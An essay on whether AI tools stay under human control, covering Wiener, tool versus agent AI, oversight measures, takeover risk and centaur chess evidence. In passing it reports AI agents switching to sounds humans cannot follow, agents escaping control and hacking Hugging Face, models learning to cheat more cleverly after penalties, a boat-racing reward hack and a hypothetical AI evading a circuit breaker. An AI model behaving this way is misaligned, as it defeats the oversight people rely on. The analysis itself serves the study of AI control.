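A person can understand a machine's finding without knowing how the machine reached it or what else it did along the way. Suppose an agent tests twenty drugs, none of which works, and uses the common standard under which a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to succeed. The chance that at least one appears to succeed is 64 per cent. If one does and the agent reports only that result, every sentence of its summary may be true, and a scientist may understand it perfectly. She would still be wrong to believe that the drug works, because the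 summary left out the evidence against it, which is the nineteen failures.

Human scientists also leave things out. Xie and Alanwar describe the research paper as a form of compression that turns a branching search into a simple story, omitting the failed experiments and much of the detail. They report on an alternative that packages the research with its raw evidence and a record of the paths the researchers explored. On two sets of test questions, answers based on these packages were right 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for answers based on the usual format.

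A user can check summaries by choosing some at random and reading all the material they are based on. This works well for common faults. If 100 of 1,000 summaries are seriously wrong, checking 20 gives her about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is wrong, the chance is 2 per cent. That may be acceptable when the summaries recommend restaurants, but less so when any one of them could lead an agent to delete a company's records.

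She could also have a second AI system read everything and report what looks suspicious. This would probably catch more than she could alone, but she would then have to trust the second system, and perhaps the same company made both. Either kind of check also needs a record that people can read. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration in early 2025 in which two voice agents speaking English discovered that they were both AIs and switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. They argue that AI systems should not reason in language, but they acknowledge that removing it would make the systems harder to audit.

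### When the machine uses the tools as well

The claim that people can match any machine by using it usually compares a machine alone with a person who has the machine. But AI agents already search the web and run programs, so a better calculator, database or chess engine can help them too. The relevant comparison is therefore between a person and an agent when both have all these tools.

Suppose a project takes an engineer ten hours, nine for calculations and one for deciding what to calculate and judging the results. A computer that did the calculations instantly would make her ten times as fast. A better computer couldn't make her any faster, because she would still need an hour for her own part. An agent that used the same computer but did her part in one minute would finish sixty times as fast as she would. As the tools improved, her part would take up a larger share of the total time,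 so her employer would have more reason to remove it.

This assumes that the agent makes the decisions as well as she does, which Deutsch would deny for any present AI. Patel asked him about a program that learns from financial history and makes a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch answered that the valuable idea would belong to the person who thought of searching for trades that way. Patel then raised AlphaZero, which had mastered Go from an almost blank neural network, and suggested that such a program would have worked out the trades itself. Deutsch accepted this for chess but not for the economy, where most value comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would want a smartphone. He said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

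Deutsch's followers find this persuasive. The essay *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who considered AI humanity's greatest threat for about a decade, until Deutsch's work convinced them that the usual case for worry rests on mistaken ideas about knowledge and personhood. If people alone can create explanations, giving an AI more tools will never make it their equal, and a person will always have to supply the ideas.

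But this answer is about originality, and a device can outpace its user without being original. A trading program can lose its owner's savings in a minute even if the owner thought of the strategy. Deutsch also made his remark in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Evidence on whether an AI can come up with something new has accumulated since then, and his argument from universality does not settle the question.

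An AGI would be different, since Deutsch expects it to have the same range of understanding as people. Hall also allows that universal explainers need not be human, according to *The Structural Problems in David Deutsch's Framework and Brett Hall's Defense*, a critic's account of their exchange. Deutsch argues that if an AGI had better tools, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. They would keep up with the AGI only if the technology worked on brains as well as computers and became available for both at about the same time.

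On Deutsch's view, people could understand anything an AGI understood, but they would have no more right to control it than to control one another. The summary of his talk describes trying to shackle an AGI's thinking as slavery.

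## Whether a tool stays under its user's control

Deutsch objects to controlling an AGI on moral grounds. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, also compares advanced machines with slaves, but Wiener doubted that anyone could remain their master. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, and nobody can have both in full. A clever Greek philosopher must often have ended up directing the duller Roman who owned him. The programmer whose work Wiener used as evidence wrote a reply to the article.

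### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener argued that a machine can finish its work long before anyone understands how it did it, and by then criticism cannot change the outcome. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall and reacts, but hits it before the car stops. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He was arguing against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

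Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers on an IBM computer. A simple checkers program looks at each possible move and measures factors such as pieces won or lost and how freely the pieces can move. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and plays the move with the highest total. The program Wiener described also learned, by periodically going back over its past games and looking for the weights that best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that such machines were no longer completely under their maker's control.

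That person was Arthur Samuel of IBM. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) includes a photograph of him playing against the program in 1959. Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote of the machine that "it does not work by magic, it does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down.

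Samuel was right that his program had no will. Anyone with the records could trace each weight it learned back to the games and to his rule for adjusting weights. But Samuel did not know good weights in advance, so he supplied a method for finding them. He was the author of everything the program did, yet he could not predict its next move well enough to beat it.

His reply also misses most of Wiener's argument, because few of Wiener's examples involve a tool with a will of its own. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because it keeps following his order. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

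However, Wiener overstated what the checkers program showed, because someone can lose every game to a machine and still be in full control of it. The program waited after each move. Samuel could think for an hour or switch the computer off, and losing a game did him no harm.

Samuel's principle is less reassuring when applied to language models. People put in all the text these models learn from, but they did not know most of what it contained.

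Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not changed his mind by the time of *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), where he wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. Two decades without a disaster count in Samuel's favour. But he also observed that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist. So most of the machines used safely in those decades gave people answers and then waited, as the checkers program did.

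### The bottle factory

One of Wiener's examples was a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt if he built up a huge stock of bottles he couldn't sell before discovering that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener gave no figures, but if the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and the owner stops it 180 days too late, he wastes 1.8 million bottles. If the factory is ten times as fast, the same delay wastes 18 million, and to keep the waste to 1.8 million he can be no more than 18 days late.

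The loss is the factory's speed multiplied by the owner's delay, which has several parts. Suppose 150 of the 180 days pass before the problem shows up in the sales figures, 25 while the owner decides what to do, and 5 while his staff shut down the line. A smarter owner might save most of the 25 days. But even if he could decide and shut down the line instantly, the faster factory would still have made 15 million unwanted bottles.

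To stay in control of a tool, a user most needs earlier information about what it is doing. Wiener made this point by describing patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their limbs. A user with a working off switch has a similar problem if she cannot tell when to press it.

The owner could instead install a device that stops the line when the warehouse holds 200,000 unsold bottles. If the warehouse is empty when sales stop, the slow factory halts after 20 days and the fast one after two. He loses 200,000 bottles either way, so the factory's speed no longer matters. But this works only if he realized in advance that he needed to count unsold bottles.

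Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so quickly and irrevocably that people cannot interfere once they have started it, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is what they really want. People can therefore try to preserve their ability to interfere or try to get the purpose right. Later writers on AI have disagreed about which to rely on.

### Tool AI and agent AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building AI that only gives advice. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* argued that the institute, which was studying how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals, had neglected this safer design. A *tool AI* would work out which action best served some aim, then show its user that action, its likely results and the alternatives. An *agent AI* would carry out the action itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps,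 which plans a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a driver can judge a route by looking at a map, but a plan to cure a disease might have a vast number of consequences, and the system would have to select a few to show the user. Selecting them well would require a model of what people care about, and building that model is a large part of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid.

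Karnofsky's design still protects users from a machine's speed, but it gives them much less protection from a plan they are unable to judge.

Even if tool AI is safer, people may not stick to it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition will push them towards agents. Having a person approve each action is slow and expensive, so companies that remove this step will do better. Gwern also argued that agents will be more capable. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time should learn more than one that only answers questions.

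Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 actions a day. If each takes a minute to review, the company needs 33 hours of review a day, or five full-time employees. If each takes five seconds, one employee can finish in under three hours, but nobody can judge much in five seconds. A competitor that skips the review saves the five salaries, and its agents don't have to wait for approval.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested a way to have automation without a single powerful agent. He described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing an engine part. Together, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, and people would decide what to use them for.

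Drexler's model limits each system's goals, which makes a mistaken goal less dangerous. It doesn't necessarily give people more time to catch mistakes. If a design service sends its work straight to a manufacturing service, a mistake reaches the factory as quickly as if one agent did both jobs.

### Present defenders of the control claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects machines to become more intelligent than people and to keep working for them. He thinks the desire to dominate is separate from intelligence, so engineers need not build it in. He proposes "objective-driven AI", a system that can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within guardrails built into its design. In August 2025 he wrote that these guardrails should include submission to humans and empathy.

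LeCun agrees with Samuel that a machine has only the aims people give it, but he treats this as something engineers still have to achieve. He has said in lectures that today's language models are not controllable in the sense he means, so his confidence applies to the kind of AI he hopes will replace them, not to the models people use now. His design also requires somebody to define submission and empathy precisely enough to build them into a machine.

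Other defenders say that people who fear losing control misunderstand the technology. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the idea of machines escaping control and wiping out humanity a science fiction trope. It points out that AI might help people survive threats such as pandemics and asteroids. That is a reason to want AI, but a machine that is very useful for designing vaccines could still be hard to stop.

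The closest present-day match for Samuel's argument is Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*. Its two writers, who claim no special knowledge of computing, see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, even in the 2026 case where agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. But they add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. That is enough to support Wiener's argument, since the bottle factory was not autonomous or self-aware either.

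### Power, capability and "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest recent case that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They compare AI with electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their argument covers AI far more advanced than today's, but they don't try to predict what comes after that, and they leave out military AI.

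Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people today differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, but can change the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them, rather than with an unaided brain. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people.

They accept that people are slow. In chess, they write, a person with an engine can hardly do better than play the engine's recommended moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts, and people remain in charge of the whole system.

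Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters for control because a supervisor is a weak safeguard if the system can persuade her to do anything. They say control will be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

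The rest of their argument depends on the difference between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is its ability to change its surroundings. An unbeatable chess engine is extremely capable, but it has no power over anything except the game. AI systems could become more capable without anyone losing control, as long as people don't let them turn capability into power.

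People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they focus on *alignment*, which means making a system's aims match those of the people it serves. In Wiener's terms, they rely on getting the purpose right, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power and keep the ability to interfere.

They also doubt that a system with a badly mistaken purpose would get far. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and no one would put it in charge of anything important. They mention a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They think such systems would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

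That is a good answer for mistakes that show up early, but Wiener's factory would have passed every early test, because its owner wanted as many bottles as possible until people stopped buying them.

### Control without following each step

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both leaving safety to the AI system's own judgement and having a person approve everything it does. In most cases, they write, the person ends up approving actions without properly checking them, or a less safe product outcompetes the one that requires approval. They agree with Gwern on this point, but unlike him, they see many methods of control between the two extremes.

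*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) helps to sort these methods by distinguishing control, which prevents failures, from oversight, which often consists of detecting failures, repairing them, or encouraging people to avoid them next time. Oversight can prevent a failure only if somebody also has control. For example, an inspector who reads last month's records is doing oversight, while a lock on the door is a form of control. With the right controls, a user has less to follow while the machine is running, but somebody has to understand a good deal before it starts.

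One such lock is the computer security principle of *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program access only to what the task requires. A company might give a travel-booking agent a payment card with a £500 limit and no access to the company's other accounts. The user can then be sure that the agent can't spend £5,000, even without knowing how it chose a flight.

The user needs to know what an agent can do by combining its permissions, which can be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to look up an employee's public posts and write a persuasive email. Each task is harmless by itself and becomes part of a fraud only through the attacker's plan. Strict limits can also make an agent useless. An agent that repairs a company's customer records must be able to change them, so it can also ruin them.

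A *circuit breaker* stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. The device in the bottle warehouse was one, and stock exchanges introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010. The user doesn't have to watch the system or react quickly, but someone has to choose the right measurement. An AI manager running the bottle factory with the single aim of making more bottles could keep the line going by renting a second warehouse, so that the count in the first stayed below the limit.

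Even so, people can often state a limit more easily than a purpose. The owner may not be able to write down everything he wants from his business, but he can say that he never wants more than 200,000 unsold bottles in total. This gives Narayanan and Kapoor's approach an advantage over one that depends on giving the machine exactly the right aims, though only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

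*Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a program does what a written specification requires. The user can trust the program without reading it, as long as the specification is right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a comparable specification for a good summary of a contract.

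An audit tests a system before its release or at intervals afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of how such a test can mislead. Epic, a health-software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This worked well on old records, but a warning is of little use once treatment has begun. An auditor could catch the error without knowing how the tool made its calculations, but she had to understand what the data meant and when each item would be available.

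In monitoring, a person watches for trouble while the system runs and steps in when necessary. JOLT Digest gives reasons to doubt that people do this well. It describes a 2016 experiment that simulated a fire, in which every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. People also get worse at spotting anomalies after watching passively for a long time. Monitoring therefore works better if the system can alert the person to unusual events, but somebody must first decide what counts as unusual.

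Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend making actions reversible wherever possible. If the bottle factory could melt down unsold bottles and get most of its money back, the 180-day delay would cost much less. The owner would still have to recognize his mistake eventually, but he could take his time. Reversibility is the most direct answer to Wiener, who worried about machines whose actions are both fast and irrevocable, but it doesn't help once strangers have read a confidential file.

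Finally, they suggest that simpler and more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones. The user would then have less to follow but would need good evidence that the supervisor will notice what matters. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the broader idea of using AI to counter AI proved inadequate in the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether companies will keep the controls in place

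These methods help only if companies use them, and Gwern's argument gives a reason to think they won't. Limits and audits cost money, just as the five reviewers did. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They compare this to factories, where people now monitor assembly lines and program robots.

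Their best evidence is from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla, which critics often accuse of testing its cars on its customers, was facing lawsuits when they wrote. They believe safety contributed to commercial success, and Cruise's loss of its licence supports this. But four companies are a small sample, and a regulator had the power to revoke that licence.

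Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that competition has often made industries less safe. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers all saved money by leaving their workers or customers to bear the risks. They credit regulation with stopping this by making companies pay for the harm they cause. They cite social media as a market that has gone wrong. People usually know which company made a car that crashes, but when a recommendation program seems to damage society, even researchers disagree about whether it is to blame, so the company has less reason to change it.

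AI agents could fall into either group. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the customer will complain that day. If it fills a company's software with code nobody understands, the problems may appear years later, after the managers who saved money by skipping review have left. Competition is more likely to preserve controls in the first situation than in the second.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see that companies will be tempted to let AI do larger jobs without human involvement. They expect the risks themselves to discourage this. That assumes companies can see the risks in time and will bear the consequences, which is more plausible for cars than for most office work.

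### Criticism and later changes

The writer Scott Alexander criticized Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability. He argued that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think human forecasters are close to the best possible. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that he had missed their point. They think human ability depends on tools and training, and that better AI will also improve the people it is compared with.

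Their reply works only as long as people contribute something the AI can't do better. The engineer no longer did, because an agent could make an hour's worth of the engineer's decisions in a minute.

In the same article, they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argued that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a very intelligent program can't sign a contract if the law requires a human signature. But such limits last only as long as people maintain them. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true, and she thinks progress on alignment is urgent.

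In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He accepted that AI's effects on jobs would be slow but was much more worried about its dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, replied that their arguments about the economy and about misuse are separate, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt AI. They want governments to spread defences throughout society, which they think will be more effective than restricting who can have the technology. The possibility of misuse also makes the control claim less reassuring than it seems, because a tool can be completely under its user's control and still be dangerous to everyone else.

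Narayanan and Kapoor revised their position later in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents got out of control. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they write that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that controlling agents "is not a solved problem". They say people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new research, in practical tools, and in changing how companies work so that employees use those tools. They remain cautiously optimistic, and they want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do.

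This is a significant change from saying that control did not seem particularly hard. If the known methods would have worked, the attack is evidence against the expectation that companies will adopt them without being forced to, not against the methods themselves. OpenAI had every reason to know about them and, in Narayanan and Kapoor's own judgement, did not protect itself adequately.

The strongest recent case against the claim that a tool stays under its user's control comes from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training language models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which presents three lectures, he argues that there could soon be billions of AI agents thinking much faster than people. He thinks shutting them down would be harder than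 it sounds. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

Christiano disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens after people catch a system misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as "normal technology", expect its makers to shut the system down, correct the fault and test it again, so each failure makes the next version safer. Christiano says that when developers penalize a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. An audit could then make matters worse, because versions with faults the auditors missed would survive it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that testers can look for it by examining a model's internal workings and using AI to help.

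They also disagree about how much time there is to find out. Christiano expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this kind of self-improvement was not close, and that if AI achieved it, their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong.

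## Chess: how long the human partner improved on the engine

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a person can hardly improve on a chess engine's moves. That would probably have been false twenty years ago, when engines could already beat the world champion but some people played better by working with an engine than by just following its moves. Chess has the longest record of a device outperforming its users, and the moves and result of every game are recorded, so we can try to estimate roughly when the human partner stopped helping.

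### Deep Blue and Advanced Chess

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games. It examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before, so the best player and the best machine were still closely matched.

Kasparov then tried playing with a computer instead of against one. In June 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a PC with chess software beside the board. Kasparov called this form of the game Advanced Chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but in León they drew 3–3. Kasparov later wrote in the New York Review of Books that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove that, but it is plausible, since a calculator also helps people who are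 bad at arithmetic more than people who are good at it.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

In Freestyle chess, a team could consist of any number of people and computers. Players called such a team a centaur, at least when a human made the final choice of move. The largest Freestyle tournaments were eight online events between 2005 and 2008, according to *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a University at Buffalo study by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. They are known as the PAL/CSS tournaments after their sponsor, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, and their organizer, the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele.

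Grandmasters with powerful computers entered the first event, in 2005, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers. Neither could have seriously challenged a grandmaster without help. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone and, more surprisingly, better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

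This lesson rests on one tournament, in which each pair of opponents played only a few games and luck mattered, yet people often quote it as if it were a general law about humans and AI. The result also doesn't show whether a good process needs a person. If Cramton and Stephen won because they had a sensible routine for consulting three computers, somebody could in principle program a fourth computer to follow it.

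### What the human did

Part of the human partner's job was choosing between engines. Programs that evaluate positions differently sometimes recommend different moves, and a person who knew their weaknesses could decide which to trust. A machine can now do this too. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a system that combines up to ten versions of DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck. The combined system played better than AlphaZero alone.

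Another part was preparing the opening, the first dozen or so moves. In Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018), the American player Wolff Morrow explains that he studied an opponent's past games for lines nobody had properly tested, then steered the new game into them. He was looking for moves that this particular opponent would answer badly, whereas an engine searches for the best move against anyone.

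The human partner's most interesting contribution was telling the engine where to search. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences, and four by each side allow more than 600 billion. An engine therefore has to drop most lines early, and it may drop one that looks bad for several moves but eventually wins. A person can play those moves on the screen and restart the engine from the later position. Morrow did this systematically, listing candidate moves in a notepad by type of piece and making the engine examine ideas it had not ranked highly.

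Jon Edwards, an American who won the world correspondence championship in 2022, gives a good example in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023). In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian champion, Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards made a bishop move on move 12 that seemed to lose a knight. Engines still rated it a mistake after days of analysis. But four moves later the bishop could capture a pawn in front of the enemy king and win by force, which the engines confirmed once Edwards started them from that point. He thought of the idea partly because he had written a book about that bishop sacrifice. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position soon afterwards and played something else.

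Edwards therefore contributed chess knowledge, while Cramton and Stephen seem to have contributed mainly skill at running computers. In both cases the engine did nearly all the calculating, and the humans made a few decisions about what it should calculate.

### Regan's comparison

To estimate how much such decisions were worth, Regan evaluated the moves rather than the tournament results, because a winning team may simply have had better computers. He used Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to search each position to a fixed depth of 19 in games that centaurs and engines had played in earlier years. He counted each competitor's moves in an event as one performance if there were at least 100, and collected 4,374 performances.

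For each performance, he calculated how often the competitor had played the same move as Stockfish 4, and the competitor's average error. If Stockfish's move would have left a player ahead by half a pawn, and the player's actual move left him ahead by a fifth of a pawn, the error is 0.3. A third measure gave less weight to errors in lopsided positions, where human players make larger errors.

For the years 2005 to 2008, Regan compared 850 Freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone. Half of the engine performances came from computer championships and half from long matches run by CEGT, a group of engine testers. If centaurs and engines had been equally good, Freestyle performances should have taken about half the places at the top of each ranking. In the ranking by agreement with Stockfish, they took 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. In the rankings by the two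 measures of error, they took slightly less than half, because the CEGT engines did so well.

The first result is good evidence that the centaurs had something the engines of their time lacked, since they more often found the move that a much later engine would choose. The second suggests that when they missed that move, their mistakes were more serious. Human interference could explain this, but so could having less time. The CEGT engines had two hours for their first 40 moves and another hour for the next 20, while Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

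Regan had already done a version of the study in 2010 with the engine Rybka 3. Many Freestyle teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so they might have matched its moves for that reason alone. Using Stockfish removed most of this problem, because in 2008 only its ancestor, Glaurung, existed. Regan also acknowledged that his analysis spent much less time on each move than the players had, rarely more than 20 seconds. He compared the analysis to a net that lets most particles through but can still show which of two ponds has more of them.

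When Regan added engines from the five years after the last PAL/CSS event, Freestyle kept its lead in matching moves and came closer to its fair share on error. This is impressive, because engines had improved a great deal by 2013. But Regan could not isolate the person's contribution, because a Freestyle team could run several engines on several computers, while a CEGT competitor was a single engine.

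### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days for each move and play from home, now through a server instead of by post. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If people can still improve on an engine's moves, it should show in these games, because the players have time to think.

Before engines were strong, the best correspondence players won often. Edwards recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Wins have since become rare in the federation's results. A world championship final normally has 17 players who all play one another, which makes 136 games.

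| Final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–12 | 136 | 101 | 74% |
| 29th | 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 34th | since December 2024 | about 57 | all | 100% |

The first two rows are counts from ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*, and the third is from the table that Edwards reprints. The last two come from reports by the official in charge of the championships, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) and its successor (Tani, 2026). The 34th final has only 15 players and was 54 per cent finished in August 2026. Its remaining games may include some wins, since a player with an advantage has a reason to play on.

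The few wins are even weaker evidence that the human partners improved on the engine than the table suggests. In the 32nd final, Steffen Bock of Germany lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on chess.com, calculates that 116 of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock were drawn. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that Bock seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, since they ended abruptly when his positions were satisfactory. Edwards won the title on a tiebreak with two wins, one against Bock and one against an opponent who had apparently entered the wrong move. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, which he drew.

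In the 33rd final, all ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, and ten people shared the title. Across the two finals, at least 23 of the 27 decisive games were lost by a player who had died, had apparently dropped out, or had entered the wrong move. An engine playing alone would have avoided all of those losses.

### What the players say

Edwards insists he won't let a computer choose his moves. His two servers together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, but he says they are still weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked and little can change quickly. In one game, engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left White a pawn ahead in an endgame that was a certain draw because Black could block every way forward. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached an endgame that he won, though the win was too far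 ahead for the engines to find.

His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows how little such planning can now achieve. He thought he could overwhelm Osipov after forcing him to advance a pawn three squares. By move 71 the pawn had advanced one square. He believed he could force the next step, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. The game ended in a draw on move 119.

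Morrow agreed in 2018 that copying an engine could give someone a fairly decent rating but would not take them to the top. He was still using a computer he had bought in 2008, which suggests that work could make up for weak hardware. But he expected that players would soon be able to choose safe openings and never lose.

Testimony like this needs some caution, because players who have put years into correspondence chess would like to believe that what they do matters. Morrow also said that AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, probably wouldn't reach the semi-finals of the main engine tournament. AlphaZero never entered it, but Leela, an engine built on the same principle, won it less than a year later.

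Edwards is more convincing when he says things he would rather not believe. In his article on AI and correspondence chess, he writes that everything has changed since engines began using neural networks, and that slow manoeuvring in locked positions may be people's main remaining hope. His best examples of beating the engines' judgement predate that change. The Lobanov game was played in 2017, twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, and he offers no comparable success since.

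### Two readings of the draws

The simplest explanation for all these draws is that the players no longer add anything. Each mostly follows a very strong engine, and two very strong engines draw. Some contributors to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, argue that people now only do harm. They point to a qualifying game in which Black captured a knight with the wrong piece and lost. Even a weak engine shows at once that the queen had to make the capture, so one contributor blames the human for interfering. The mistake might also have been another slip in entering a move.

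The other explanation is that play is now so close to perfect that whatever the players add doesn't show in the results. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. If so, a player who makes no serious mistakes can't lose, and a better opponent wins no extra games against them. Similarly, two sensible adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, even if one of them has a brilliant partner. On this view, Edwards may evaluate some positions better than his engines do and still be unable to score more points.

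Edwards' evidence on how much hardware mattered is mixed. He writes that Russian players finished near the bottom of a team championship because sanctions cut them off from high-performance computers, which suggests the machine mattered more than the person. Yet three of the ten people who shared the 33rd title were Russian. If they too were short of computing power, even a weaker machine was enough to avoid losing, and we can't learn much from the results of a final about differences in strength of any kind.

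The finals could not show whether humans still improved on the engine, because both sides in every game had a human partner. If each human added the same amount, the results would be even whether that amount was large or zero.

### A match that could decide it

The obvious test is a match between centaurs and the same engine playing alone, with equal computers and equal time. A contributor to the Lichess discussion suggests entering an ICCF tournament and playing whatever Stockfish recommends after three minutes. If the engine lost games to centaurs, that would be strong evidence that the human partners add something. If it drew every game, as the contributor expects, the result would not settle which of the two explanations is right.

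Engine tournaments get around this by starting games from openings that give one side enough of an advantage that it should win about half the time. Each pair of opponents plays the same opening twice, swapping colours. If the favoured side gets the same result in both games, the opponents are level. If one competitor wins with the favoured side and draws with the other, it scores 1½–½ and has shown that it is better.

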